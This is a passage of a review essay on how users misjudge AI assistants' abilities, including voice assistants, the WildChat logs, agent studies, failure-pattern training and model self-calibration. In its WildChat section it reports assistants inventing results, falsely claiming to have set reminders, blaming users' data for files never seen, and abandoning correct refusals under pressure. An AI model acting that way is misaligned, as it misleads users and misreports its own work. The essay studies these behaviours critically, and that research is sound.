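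A few failures are weak evidence of what a system with dozens of functions can do, especially if it misheard the request. These users mentioned misunderstood words or commands more often than any other problem, and four of the five women said the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice. A user whose request is misheard may conclude that Siri cannot do a task it never attempted.

Half of the users said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt lost among the possibilities, and others assumed there were very few. The people who tested PLANES around 1980 had also kept to a narrow range of requests, but some may have expected little of a computer from the start. Luger and Sellen's users, by contrast, began with high hopes and lowered them. The assistants' jokes may have raised those hopes, because a scripted reply to a riddle suggests that the assistant will understand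 other things equally well.

Two of the 14, by contrast, read about Siri's functions, tested different wordings and built up to complicated requests. One told Siri who his parents were so he could ask it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Frequent users also reported that a success encouraged them to look for other things the assistant could do, so early results can widen a person's use as well as narrow it. But these two had stronger reasons to persist than the others. One had bought his phone to see whether Siri could help the disabled people he worked with. The interviews cannot separate the effect of testing from that of wanting the assistant to work.

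Using an assistant for only a few tasks can also be sensible. Several people refused to let the assistant make phone calls because it might ring someone they had not spoken to in years.

Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017), in *What can I help you with?*, spoke to 20 people, most of whom rarely or never used Siri. Some didn't trust it even to set alarms, and one said that having to check the alarm defeated the purpose. Many of their other reasons for not using it much had nothing to do with its competence. They felt embarrassed to talk to a phone on a bus, worried about what Apple did with the recordings, and disliked being sent to Apple's maps instead of Google's. A log of someone using only three functions therefore does not prove that they misjudged the rest.

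The day before the discussions, each participant had tried six set tasks, such as sending a text and finding a recipe. Some were impressed by how well Siri did, although they often needed several attempts. Many had noticed that its speech recognition was much better than in the first version. People who have given up on an assistant don't usually get a set of tasks that prompts them to try it again, which makes Gans's abstention trap hard to escape.

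### Requests for abilities the assistant lacked

Voice assistants usually made it clear that they had failed, even if only by offering a web search, but LLMs often don't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) used a large set of logs that shows how people and an LLM behave when a request is impossible. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Anonymous users got free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a website in return for sharing their conversations.

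WildChat suits this purpose because the website's settings are public. The assistant could not open web pages, run code, receive files, produce pictures or remember earlier conversations, so these abilities were outside its conceptual coverage. A request that assumed one of them may therefore reflect a false positive expectation, and researchers could identify such requests without knowing whether the assistant's answer was right.

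The team searched the 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code for eight kinds of mistaken assumption, chosen because the logs contained clear cases of each. They dropped vaguer kinds. For example, a person who asks whether a program "works" may expect the assistant to run it or may just want an opinion, and the annotators could not agree which. An LLM flagged every conversation that might fit, two others narrowed down and labelled the candidates, and at least one researcher then checked each one. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 candidates remained, and 450 of them contained at least one of the eight assumptions.

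That is about 4 per cent of the conversations. The true share is probably higher, because the second LLM discarded about half of the first one's suggestions before anyone read them. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the team used a longer and looser list and found such assumptions in 10 per cent. Even 4 per cent is substantial for users who, according to WildChat's creators, were mostly connected with the IT industry.

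Four kinds of assumption accounted for nearly all the cases.

| What the request assumed | Example | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | Read the documentation at this link | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| A calculator | Work out 7.64 × 22.4 | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| The ability to run code | Run this program and test it | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
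| Pictures, sound or other non-text output | Make an image of a horse with three heads | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The other four each appeared in five to eight conversations. People expected the assistant to remember an earlier session, access files or programs on their computer, know the latest version of a piece of software, or clear the conversation when they typed "clear".

The assistant explicitly refused in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals by searching its replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to", so they missed milder warnings, such as a note that a script might need adjusting to the real web page. In other conversations, the assistant wrote a program for the user to run instead, attempted the task without comment, or replied as if it had done something it could not do. For example, it told one person that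 it had set a reminder for a phone call two days later.

Some of the invented results were hard to recognise. One user gave the assistant eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a program to find out and then displayed the supposed output, two sets of four numbers. Both sets add up to 389, so someone who checked only the addition would have accepted them. But one includes a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was among those the user gave.

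Another user asked for a program to analyse weather data at a link. The assistant guessed that the file had columns named "Month", "Day" and "Hour". When the program failed, it told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly and that these columns existed. The user could see that the program had failed, but the assistant pointed to the user's data and did not say that it had never seen the file.

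The assistant did not always maintain its refusals. One person repeatedly asked to see a log file whose location the assistant had made up for an example. The assistant first replied, correctly, that it had no access to any such file, but after more requests it supplied invented contents. A user who has seen this could reasonably conclude that asking again can overcome a refusal, and a few users in the logs did insist that the assistant could do what it had just declined to do.

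The last two columns of the table suggest that people learn from failures they can see. A text-only LLM can easily make up a summary of a web page it has not read, but it can hardly fake a picture. None of the 62 users who asked for pictures or other non-text output did so in a second conversation. If each had had a one-in-ten chance of asking again, as with requests to run code, the chance of no repeats would have been about 0.15 per cent (0.9⁶²). At the other extreme, 26 users kept sending links and accounted for nearly half of the conversations that assumed internet access.

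O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who wanted a picture and didn't get one may have left for another website, while those who received a convincing summary came back. The logs cannot rule out this alternative explanation. The refusal rates are also not quite comparable, because the team excluded requests for calculations, code results or pictures if the user seemed happy to receive a program instead. This raised the share of refusals among the remaining conversations. The team also identified users by internet address, which several people may share.

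An impossible request does not always reflect a false belief. The team marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. A student who pastes in an assignment that ends "attach a screenshot" may not have thought about whether the assistant can take one. Other users may have been testing the assistant. A user's belief is only occasionally clear from the log. One person playing a chess-like game asked the assistant to pick moves with a random function, and later insisted that a real function must have produced the numbers. The assistant then admitted that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

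The same requests may now be reasonable. In 2023, OpenAI had already given some paying subscribers a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, while WildChat's users were talking to GPT-4 without it. Chat windows that look alike can have different abilities, so a person who learned from WildChat that chatbots cannot read links would wrongly expect the same of one that can.

### Agents that stop working

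People have more to misjudge when an assistant acts as well as answers. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Both are AI agents, LLM-based systems that carry out a task in many steps and can operate a computer for the user. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. In an hour-long video call, each attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk or deciding how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

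Fourteen of the 31 users met at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without showing an error message, and many users did not notice that anything was wrong. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing," and put this down to their own ignorance. Others blamed the website or their computer's security settings.

These failures were silent even though they produced no result, because a stalled agent looks much like a busy one. Agents can take several minutes over a task, so waiting is sensible, but the user loses time they could have spent trying something else.

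Users also misjudged what the agents needed from them. When people asked Operator to make slides, it asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Others typed only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. One person expected to have to supply source material, but the agent did all the research.

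Participants still liked the agents, with average scores for each combination of agent and task ranging from 70 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Operator got the lowest score for making slides, where websites often blocked it, so people noticed that the task had gone badly even if they did not know why.

Shome and colleagues chose tasks that the agents could do, and people generally completed them. The results are therefore better evidence of how newcomers interpret a failure than of how often agents fail. Shome and colleagues do not report how many of the 14 participants missed an error, and the interviewers' questions during long stoppages probably alerted some who would otherwise have kept waiting. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and later agents may report their difficulties more clearly.

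### How people explain a failure

How people interpret a failure depends partly on what they think they are using. Brachman and colleagues studied 24 employees of a large international technology company who looked up information with an agentic chatbot. Sousa (2025) summarises the results in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*. Seventeen people talked about the chatbot's search capabilities, and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged an answer by simple features such as its length, and people were highly confident in incorrect answers. Sixteen wanted more detail about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of them opened the details provided.

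According to O'Brien and colleagues, the people in Brachman's study also expected the chatbot to answer from documents it had retrieved, not from its training. That describes a search engine reasonably well, but someone who expects it of a chatbot will worry about whether the source is reliable and may not consider that a statement might have no source.

*“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023) found that some users pictured ChatGPT as a "super searcher", while others thought of it as magic or as a program that puts likely words together. Trust in chatbots does not seem to depend on understanding them. In interviews for CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026), people who used chatbots to follow the news generally trusted them, though few knew much about how they work.

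Expertise changes how people explain a failure. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and receive nonsensical replies. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used LLMs interpreted these replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. To the novices, an assistant that had been polite and soothing suddenly seemed either alien, or humanlike and possibly hostile.

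In the voice assistant interviews, users with technical knowledge had modest expectations, blamed the technology when it failed and tried other commands. Users without that knowledge had expected more. They were more likely to decide that the assistant could not learn, so they experimented less. They also tended to blame themselves. "I wasn't using the right words," said one. The agent users who suspected their own computers were making a similar mistake. But O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people without expertise in LLMs wrote instructions for one and attributed its failures to the model's limits rather than to their own wording.

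Like users of database interfaces, people then rephrase or give up, depending on what they blame. The novices in Rapp's study were worse off, because someone who thinks a machine acts on a whim has little reason to look for a pattern in its errors.

Recognising an error as an error is a better start, but it does not let a person predict which request will fail next. Rapp and colleagues' study also involved obvious nonsense, and people who recognise that as a malfunction may be no better than anyone else at noticing a plausible wrong answer.

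### Consultants inside and outside the boundary

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested skilled professionals on work where the errors were plausible. They assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. Some consultants received 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, about developing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks on average and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher than that of consultants without it.

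Other consultants received a business case that the researchers had designed to be outside GPT-4's abilities. The right recommendation depended on details in a set of interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to hold everything they needed. About 84 per cent of the consultants without GPT-4 got it right, compared with between 60 and 70 per cent of those with it, depending on whether they had also received a short introduction to using it. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

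Most of the consultants without GPT-4 solved the case, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Some of those with GPT-4 must have accepted a worse analysis than they would have produced on their own, even though they had the interview notes in front of them. Relying on GPT-4 had helped a great deal in the first set of tasks, and nothing about the second assignment indicated that it was a different kind of task.

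The researchers picked the case because it was hard for GPT-4, so the experiment does not show how much of a consultant's ordinary work lay outside the boundary. A current model might well solve the case. The consultants also did not have months to learn GPT-4's weaknesses, unlike someone who uses one model every day.

### Whether long use improves judgement

Testing the same people when they start using an LLM and again after months of use would show directly whether experience helps them judge which of its answers to trust. Recent studies are mostly less direct. The closest is a laboratory comparison that O'Brien and colleagues cite, in which first-time users of Copilot, a programming assistant, over-relied on it more than experienced users did. This result is encouraging, but the two groups were different people. Users who trusted Copilot too much at first may have learned to rely on it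 less, or they may have had bad experiences and stopped using it.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, followed individuals for longer. Thirty-six undergraduates donated 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, and the researchers looked for conversation features that predicted whether a student would keep using ChatGPT. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of greater use the following week, ahead of success at any kind of task. When ChatGPT declined a task by stating a limitation, engagement fell at least as much as it did after an outright error.

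This measures whether students kept using ChatGPT, not how well they judged its answers. An apology often means that a student has noticed a mistake and pointed it out, so the students who kept coming back may have been the ones who checked its answers. But LLMs also tend to give way to users who are wrong, and then an apology would confirm a false belief. People could learn what the system cannot do from plain statements of its limitations, but in these logs such statements went with people using ChatGPT less. That fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that some of the WildChat users who never repeated an impossible request had left. It also gives a company that wants returning customers a reason to prefer an assistant that attempts every request.

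Some people already have knowledge that helps them decide what to use an LLM for. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who lived with mental health conditions and had used LLMs for support. The participants considered LLMs useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for crises, trauma or complicated social situations. They based these judgments largely on their experience of therapy, which gave them a standard of comparison that people asking about an unfamiliar subject lack. The study did not test whether the judgments were correct.

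Refusals do not reliably show what an LLM cannot do, because a company may instruct or train it to decline requests that it could handle competently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used LLMs for mental health support and 21 professionals. Thirteen of the users had had a request refused. In later interviews, both groups wanted earlier and fuller disclosure of what an LLM would and would not do, since people had formed their expectations long before they received a refusal.

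When an LLM refuses a request, the user has to work out whether it lacks the ability or is following a policy, and the stated reason may not help. In one WildChat conversation, the assistant declined to collect data from a website on the grounds that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but it could not have collected the data anyway because it had no internet access.

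## Trials of teaching people where a model fails

Users who cannot spot a model's errors might learn about them from someone who has already checked many of its answers. USL's trainers could take their list of restrictions from the system's grammar, but anyone teaching an LLM's limits has to work them out from its mistakes.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the job into four stages:

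1. Collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, and sort them into right and wrong.
2. Use a program to find groups of questions on which the model errs unusually often, and describe each group in plain English.
3. Teach users these failure patterns as advice, such as not to use the LLM for linear equations in one variable.
4. Test the users to see whether the teaching worked.

The first stage limits the method to questions that have a right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an LLM's output can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to classify as right or wrong.

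### Traffic lights and exam questions

According to Stringham and colleagues, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to carry out all four stages. To find cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, Mozannar's team first had to record how well people did alone and when they accepted the AI's answer.

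Their program converted each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar items had similar numbers. It then searched for clusters where the same advice, to use the AI or to ignore it, would improve on what people already did. An LLM described each cluster after seeing 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The program looked for counterexamples to the description, and the LLM revised it. One early description mentioned a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The revised version added that the road was uncongested, which the LLM had missed because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some.

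Each cluster became a short lesson. The user attempted one example while seeing the AI's answer, then found out who was right. Next, they saw the cluster's description, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI were on that cluster. Users repeated the lessons they got wrong.

The team tried this on two tasks. In one, people used an image detector to help them decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and saw GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation.

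| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who had taken the lessons used the detector's answer on 25.5 per cent of images, compared with 16.5 per cent for those who hadn't, so the lessons did not simply make people warier of the detector.

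On the exam questions, the lessons had no detectable effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. Showing people the advice beside each question, without lessons, may have done harm, but the drop of about five points was not significant after correction (p = 0.101).

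The comparison groups also received some teaching, because every participant saw a card with basic facts about the AI. In the traffic-light task, the card gave average accuracy as 78 per cent for the detector and 72 per cent for people, and listed some strengths and weaknesses. For example, the detector was right on 90 per cent of images with more than five traffic lights, but on only 62 per cent of those with one to four. The experiments therefore measured what lessons add to a short list of known limitations, not the effect of the list itself. Users could also read in some of GPT-3.5's explanations that the question did not contain enough information to answer it, which gave them reason to be suspicious without a lesson.

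### Whether an LLM's errors form groups

Stringham and colleagues tried to explain why teaching people about the LLM had failed. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors were scattered over so many small groups that nobody could usefully learn them. To check this, they defined two measures. Let *W* be all the questions a model gets wrong, *C* all the ones it gets right, and *G* a group of questions with something in common. Vertical bars mean "the number of questions in", and ∩ means "that are also in".

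coverage(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors. The error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones inside the group. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 40 wrong, an overall error rate of 20 per cent. Three possible groups follow.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate on all other questions |
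|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency conversions | 12 | 8 | 12/40 = 30% | 12/8 = 1.5 | 15.6% |
| Anything with a number in it | 32 | 68 | 32/40 = 80% | 32/68 = 0.47 | 8.0% |
| Leap years | 2 | 1 | 2/40 = 5% | 2/1 = 2 | 19.3% |

The best lesson is to avoid the model for currency conversions. Avoiding it for leap years is sound advice but prevents hardly any errors. Most errors are prevented if users avoid it for anything with a number, but they then give up 68 right answers.

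Stringham and colleagues treated a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. They accept that a lower threshold would suit work such as medical diagnosis. They then grouped questions by labels already in the test collections. One collection, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills.

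| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health subjects | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics subjects | 5 (all of them) | 100% |

So errors do fall into groups, and a lack of groups cannot explain why the lessons failed. But knowing the groups may not help a user much. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill and always avoided it would still face almost 89 per cent of its errors. From the 100 per cent in the last row, a user could learn only not to use GPT-3.5 for exam mathematics at all.

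These figures depend on labels that teachers and examiners devised for their own purposes, and other groupings might capture more of the errors. The team also left out one skill with zero accuracy because it would have skewed the error ratios. Users would most want to know about that skill, unless the zero came from faulty marking.

### Describing the groups automatically

Most collections of real requests have no such labels, so a program has to find the groups. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods on questions whose groups they already knew. They had an LLM rate how well the resulting descriptions matched those groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

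The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. It averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used averaged between 2.4 and 3.1. Adding the model's step-by-step reasoning to the methods' input helped in some cases and hurt in others.

A low-scoring description can mislead users. One of the known groups was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 4 mentioned a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division. Another, which scored 2, mentioned complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", and would have led users to avoid the wrong problems. A single group was also no easier to describe than several. The simplest method scored 3.0 on GPT-4o's one weak skill and 3.7 on GPT-3.5's five. Since the rating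 counts only the best match for each known group, adding patterns that don't exist doesn't lower a method's score.

### Testing whether people can predict failure

The last possible explanation was the choice of test. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how many questions people and the AI got right together. Stringham and colleagues asked people only to judge whether they should use GPT-3.5 for a question, not to answer it.

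The researchers first tried to recruit online, but in a pilot with reworded instructions they trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task. They then turned to their own network and recruited 20 doctoral students in language processing and friends of theirs. For each of 20 exam questions, participants chose to use the AI, not to use it, or to answer "uncertain". They then learned the patterns from the 2023 experiment and judged the same 20 questions again.

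Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large by the usual standard (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the rest. After the lessons, some participants' accuracy was still as low as 25 per cent.

The average combines large gains on some subjects with large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on "global facts" and from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics. It fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. Nearly all the subjects that improved appeared by name in the descriptions, and none of the four that got worse did. Plain-English descriptions are also imprecise, so people have to guess which questions they cover. Participants had learned that GPT-3.5 did well on questions related to sociology,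 and they seem to have decided that moral scenarios counted as sociology.

The headline result has a more serious problem. Five questions in each set matched none of the patterns, and the right response was to say so. Nobody did this before the lessons, but people could hardly have known that no pattern applied before they had seen the patterns. After the lessons, 63 per cent of responses were right. If these were five of the 20 questions, they alone raised the average score by 0.63 × 5/20, or about 16 percentage points, which is most of the improvement. The study also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without lessons. The study is good evidence that people can learn a set of rules in about an hour, but rather weaker evidence that the rules made them better at forecasting GPT-3.5's errors.

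### Why a better forecast may not raise accuracy

Stringham and colleagues did not measure joint accuracy again, so the contrast between the two measures comes from different experiments with different people. There is still reason to expect a contrast, because knowing that a model will fail does not help people who cannot do the task themselves.

People working alone got about 53 per cent of the exam questions right. If a lesson identifies 20 questions in every 100 on which the LLM is right only 45 per cent of the time, a user who recognises all 20 and answers them alone will get 10.6 right instead of 9. This raises the overall score by less than two percentage points. A user who could answer 90 per cent of the 20 correctly would gain nine points.

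Following the advice can even lower the score. If the LLM gets 60 per cent of a group right, the group's error ratio is 0.67, well above the threshold for teaching, but a person who would get 53 per cent right should still take the LLM's answer. With the traffic lights, people and the detector were about equally good overall, so a person had a fair chance of doing better where the detector was unusually weak.

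In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year Estonian school pupils eight mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of the puzzles. The pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times, but in 47 of those cases they chose another wrong answer.

In both experiments people had to give an answer. At work they can often ask a colleague, look something up or leave the question open, which makes a correct forecast more useful than these scores suggest, provided they act on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates cases where feedback fails to change what people say they believe about an AI from cases where it changes their stated belief about the AI but not how much they rely on it. A test that measures only forecasts would miss the second kind.

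### Courses in AI literacy

Most teaching about AI explains in general terms how LLMs work, warns that they make mistakes and encourages people to check, without naming particular failure patterns. Puppart and Aru tested a short version of this teaching. Nineteen of their pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, illustrated with real errors. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

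| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Pupils who read the full text accepted right advice 14 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 25 points for the others. If anything, the text made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. With so few pupils, though, the true effect on accepting wrong advice could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise.

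Puppart and Aru contrast this with two earlier successes. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text reduced overreliance when it warned people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust an LLM differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin also told people when to be careful, whereas the Estonian text didn't indicate which puzzles ChatGPT would get wrong.

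A longer course had better results with younger pupils. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Two days later, all of them worked on six science problems with an LLM. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the LLM needed.

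Workshop pupils accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7 per cent. When workshop pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. They also judged the LLM's answers more accurately, but their own final answers were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. They were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The workshop had given them practice in checking answers and trying again, which they could do without knowing where the LLM was weak. The school had assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

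University students can also become more sceptical by seeing many errors. Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, had 42 students use a deliberately weak model throughout a course. By the end, students who had to think for themselves before consulting it rated AI less credible than did students who could use it freely (5.65 against 6.60). They did not measure whether the lower rating was more accurate. One student reasoned that if small models hallucinate this much, bigger ones must be far worse, which is a poor guide to how a stronger model performs.

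Even substantial training leaves people vulnerable to plausible errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including critical evaluation of output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors given the altered advice scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The planted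 errors also followed no pattern that a course could have taught.

Many reports of success rely on participants' assessments of themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of an LLM in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell in both groups. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) describes hands-on sessions for about 400 people, who consistently reported a better mental model of how LLMs work, but it included no controlled test. Such self-reports warrant caution. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own dealings with AI did not correlate with their scores (r = 0.01). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which ChatGPT users with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance more.

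Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied behaviour instead. They followed 87 university educators through an online course on AI's abilities and limits, where they could build, test and release chatbots. The course produced 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over 18 months. The educators' tests did not match what people later did with the chatbots, so even a careful tester may learn about different limits from the ones users encounter.

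### The cost of keeping lessons up to date

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, and current models would get most of these school problems right, so these particular patterns are of little use today. Each new model needs a new set, because little carries over from one model to another. On the same 4,900 problems, Stringham and colleagues found one group worth teaching for GPT-4o, four for Claude 3 Opus, five for GPT-3.5, and seven each for Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku.

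A program can repeat part of this work for each new model by asking a fixed set of questions, marking the answers and having an LLM describe the errors. But finding enough errors takes more questions as models improve. At an error rate of 20 per cent, 500 marked answers contain about 100 errors, while at 1 per cent, finding that many takes about 10,000 answers. Weak groups also become harder to act on as their error rates fall. If the worst group has an error ratio of 0.05, then 20 of every 21 answers in it are right, and a user who avoids the group gives up 20 right answers to avoid one wrong one. Checking the answers would make more sense, if the user is able to check them.

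The time users spend is harder to reduce. Stringham and colleagues' participants needed up to an hour and a quarter, including both tests, to learn about one model on one kind of exam question. After an update, they would have to unlearn outdated rules and learn new ones, or risk falling into Gans's abstention trap. The habits that Clerc and colleagues taught don't go out of date in this way, though nobody has yet checked whether pupils keep them for longer than two days.

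## What models can tell users about their own limits

A lesson about a model's failure patterns applies to one version and has to be rewritten for the next. If the model itself warned users when a request was likely to fail, each new version would come with its own warnings, and users would not have to recognise risky requests on their own. The diagnostic messages of the 1980s came from programs that could detect where their analysis had stopped. An LLM has no such stopping point to detect, so it has to estimate its chance of being right, and its warnings can be no better than those estimates.

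### Two ways to misjudge

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates the tasks the model will get right from those it will get wrong. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the invented example below, three models attempt the same five tasks and get the same three right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
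|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the three successes | 60%, 60%, 60% | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95%, 90%, 80% |
| Estimates for the two failures | 60%, 60% | 85%, 85% | 90%, 70% |
| Average estimate | 60% | 91% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Model A's estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Model B is overconfident by 31 percentage points, yet its failures all come with an estimate of 85 per cent, so a user who noticed this could avoid every one.

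The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Model C's three successes and two failures make six pairs. The success has the higher estimate in four pairs and the lower estimate in one, and the remaining pair is tied, so the AUROC is (4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75. Random estimates would average 0.5.

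Overconfidence is easier to correct than uninformative estimates. A developer who knows that a model's estimates are about 30 points too high can lower them all before users see them. Raising or lowering all of Model A's estimates by the same amount would not make them informative.

### Forecasts about programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both qualities. They gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one before attempting any. The prompt warned that a wrong forecast could lead to a very costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks separately.

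Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where more capable models tended to be less overconfident and better at making the distinction. Barkan and colleagues had switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model that reasons first can solve the task before predicting whether it will succeed.

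The second experiment tested whether experience of failure would help. A model received nine job offers, each for one programming task. It could decline a job or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. It saw the result of each job it accepted before the next offer. Half the jobs were tasks that all the models had solved earlier, and half were tasks that all of them had failed, so a model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

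Across 512 such sequences, every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience, mainly by turning down more work, since their discrimination improved only slightly. All the models made roughly sensible decisions about which jobs to take given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

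These tasks were probably easier to judge than ordinary work, because the experiment left out every task that only some models could solve.

In the third experiment, ten models tried to repair faults in real software on 499 tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. They could take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve, because a model that has read the code and tried a repair has much more information than one that has only read the request. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

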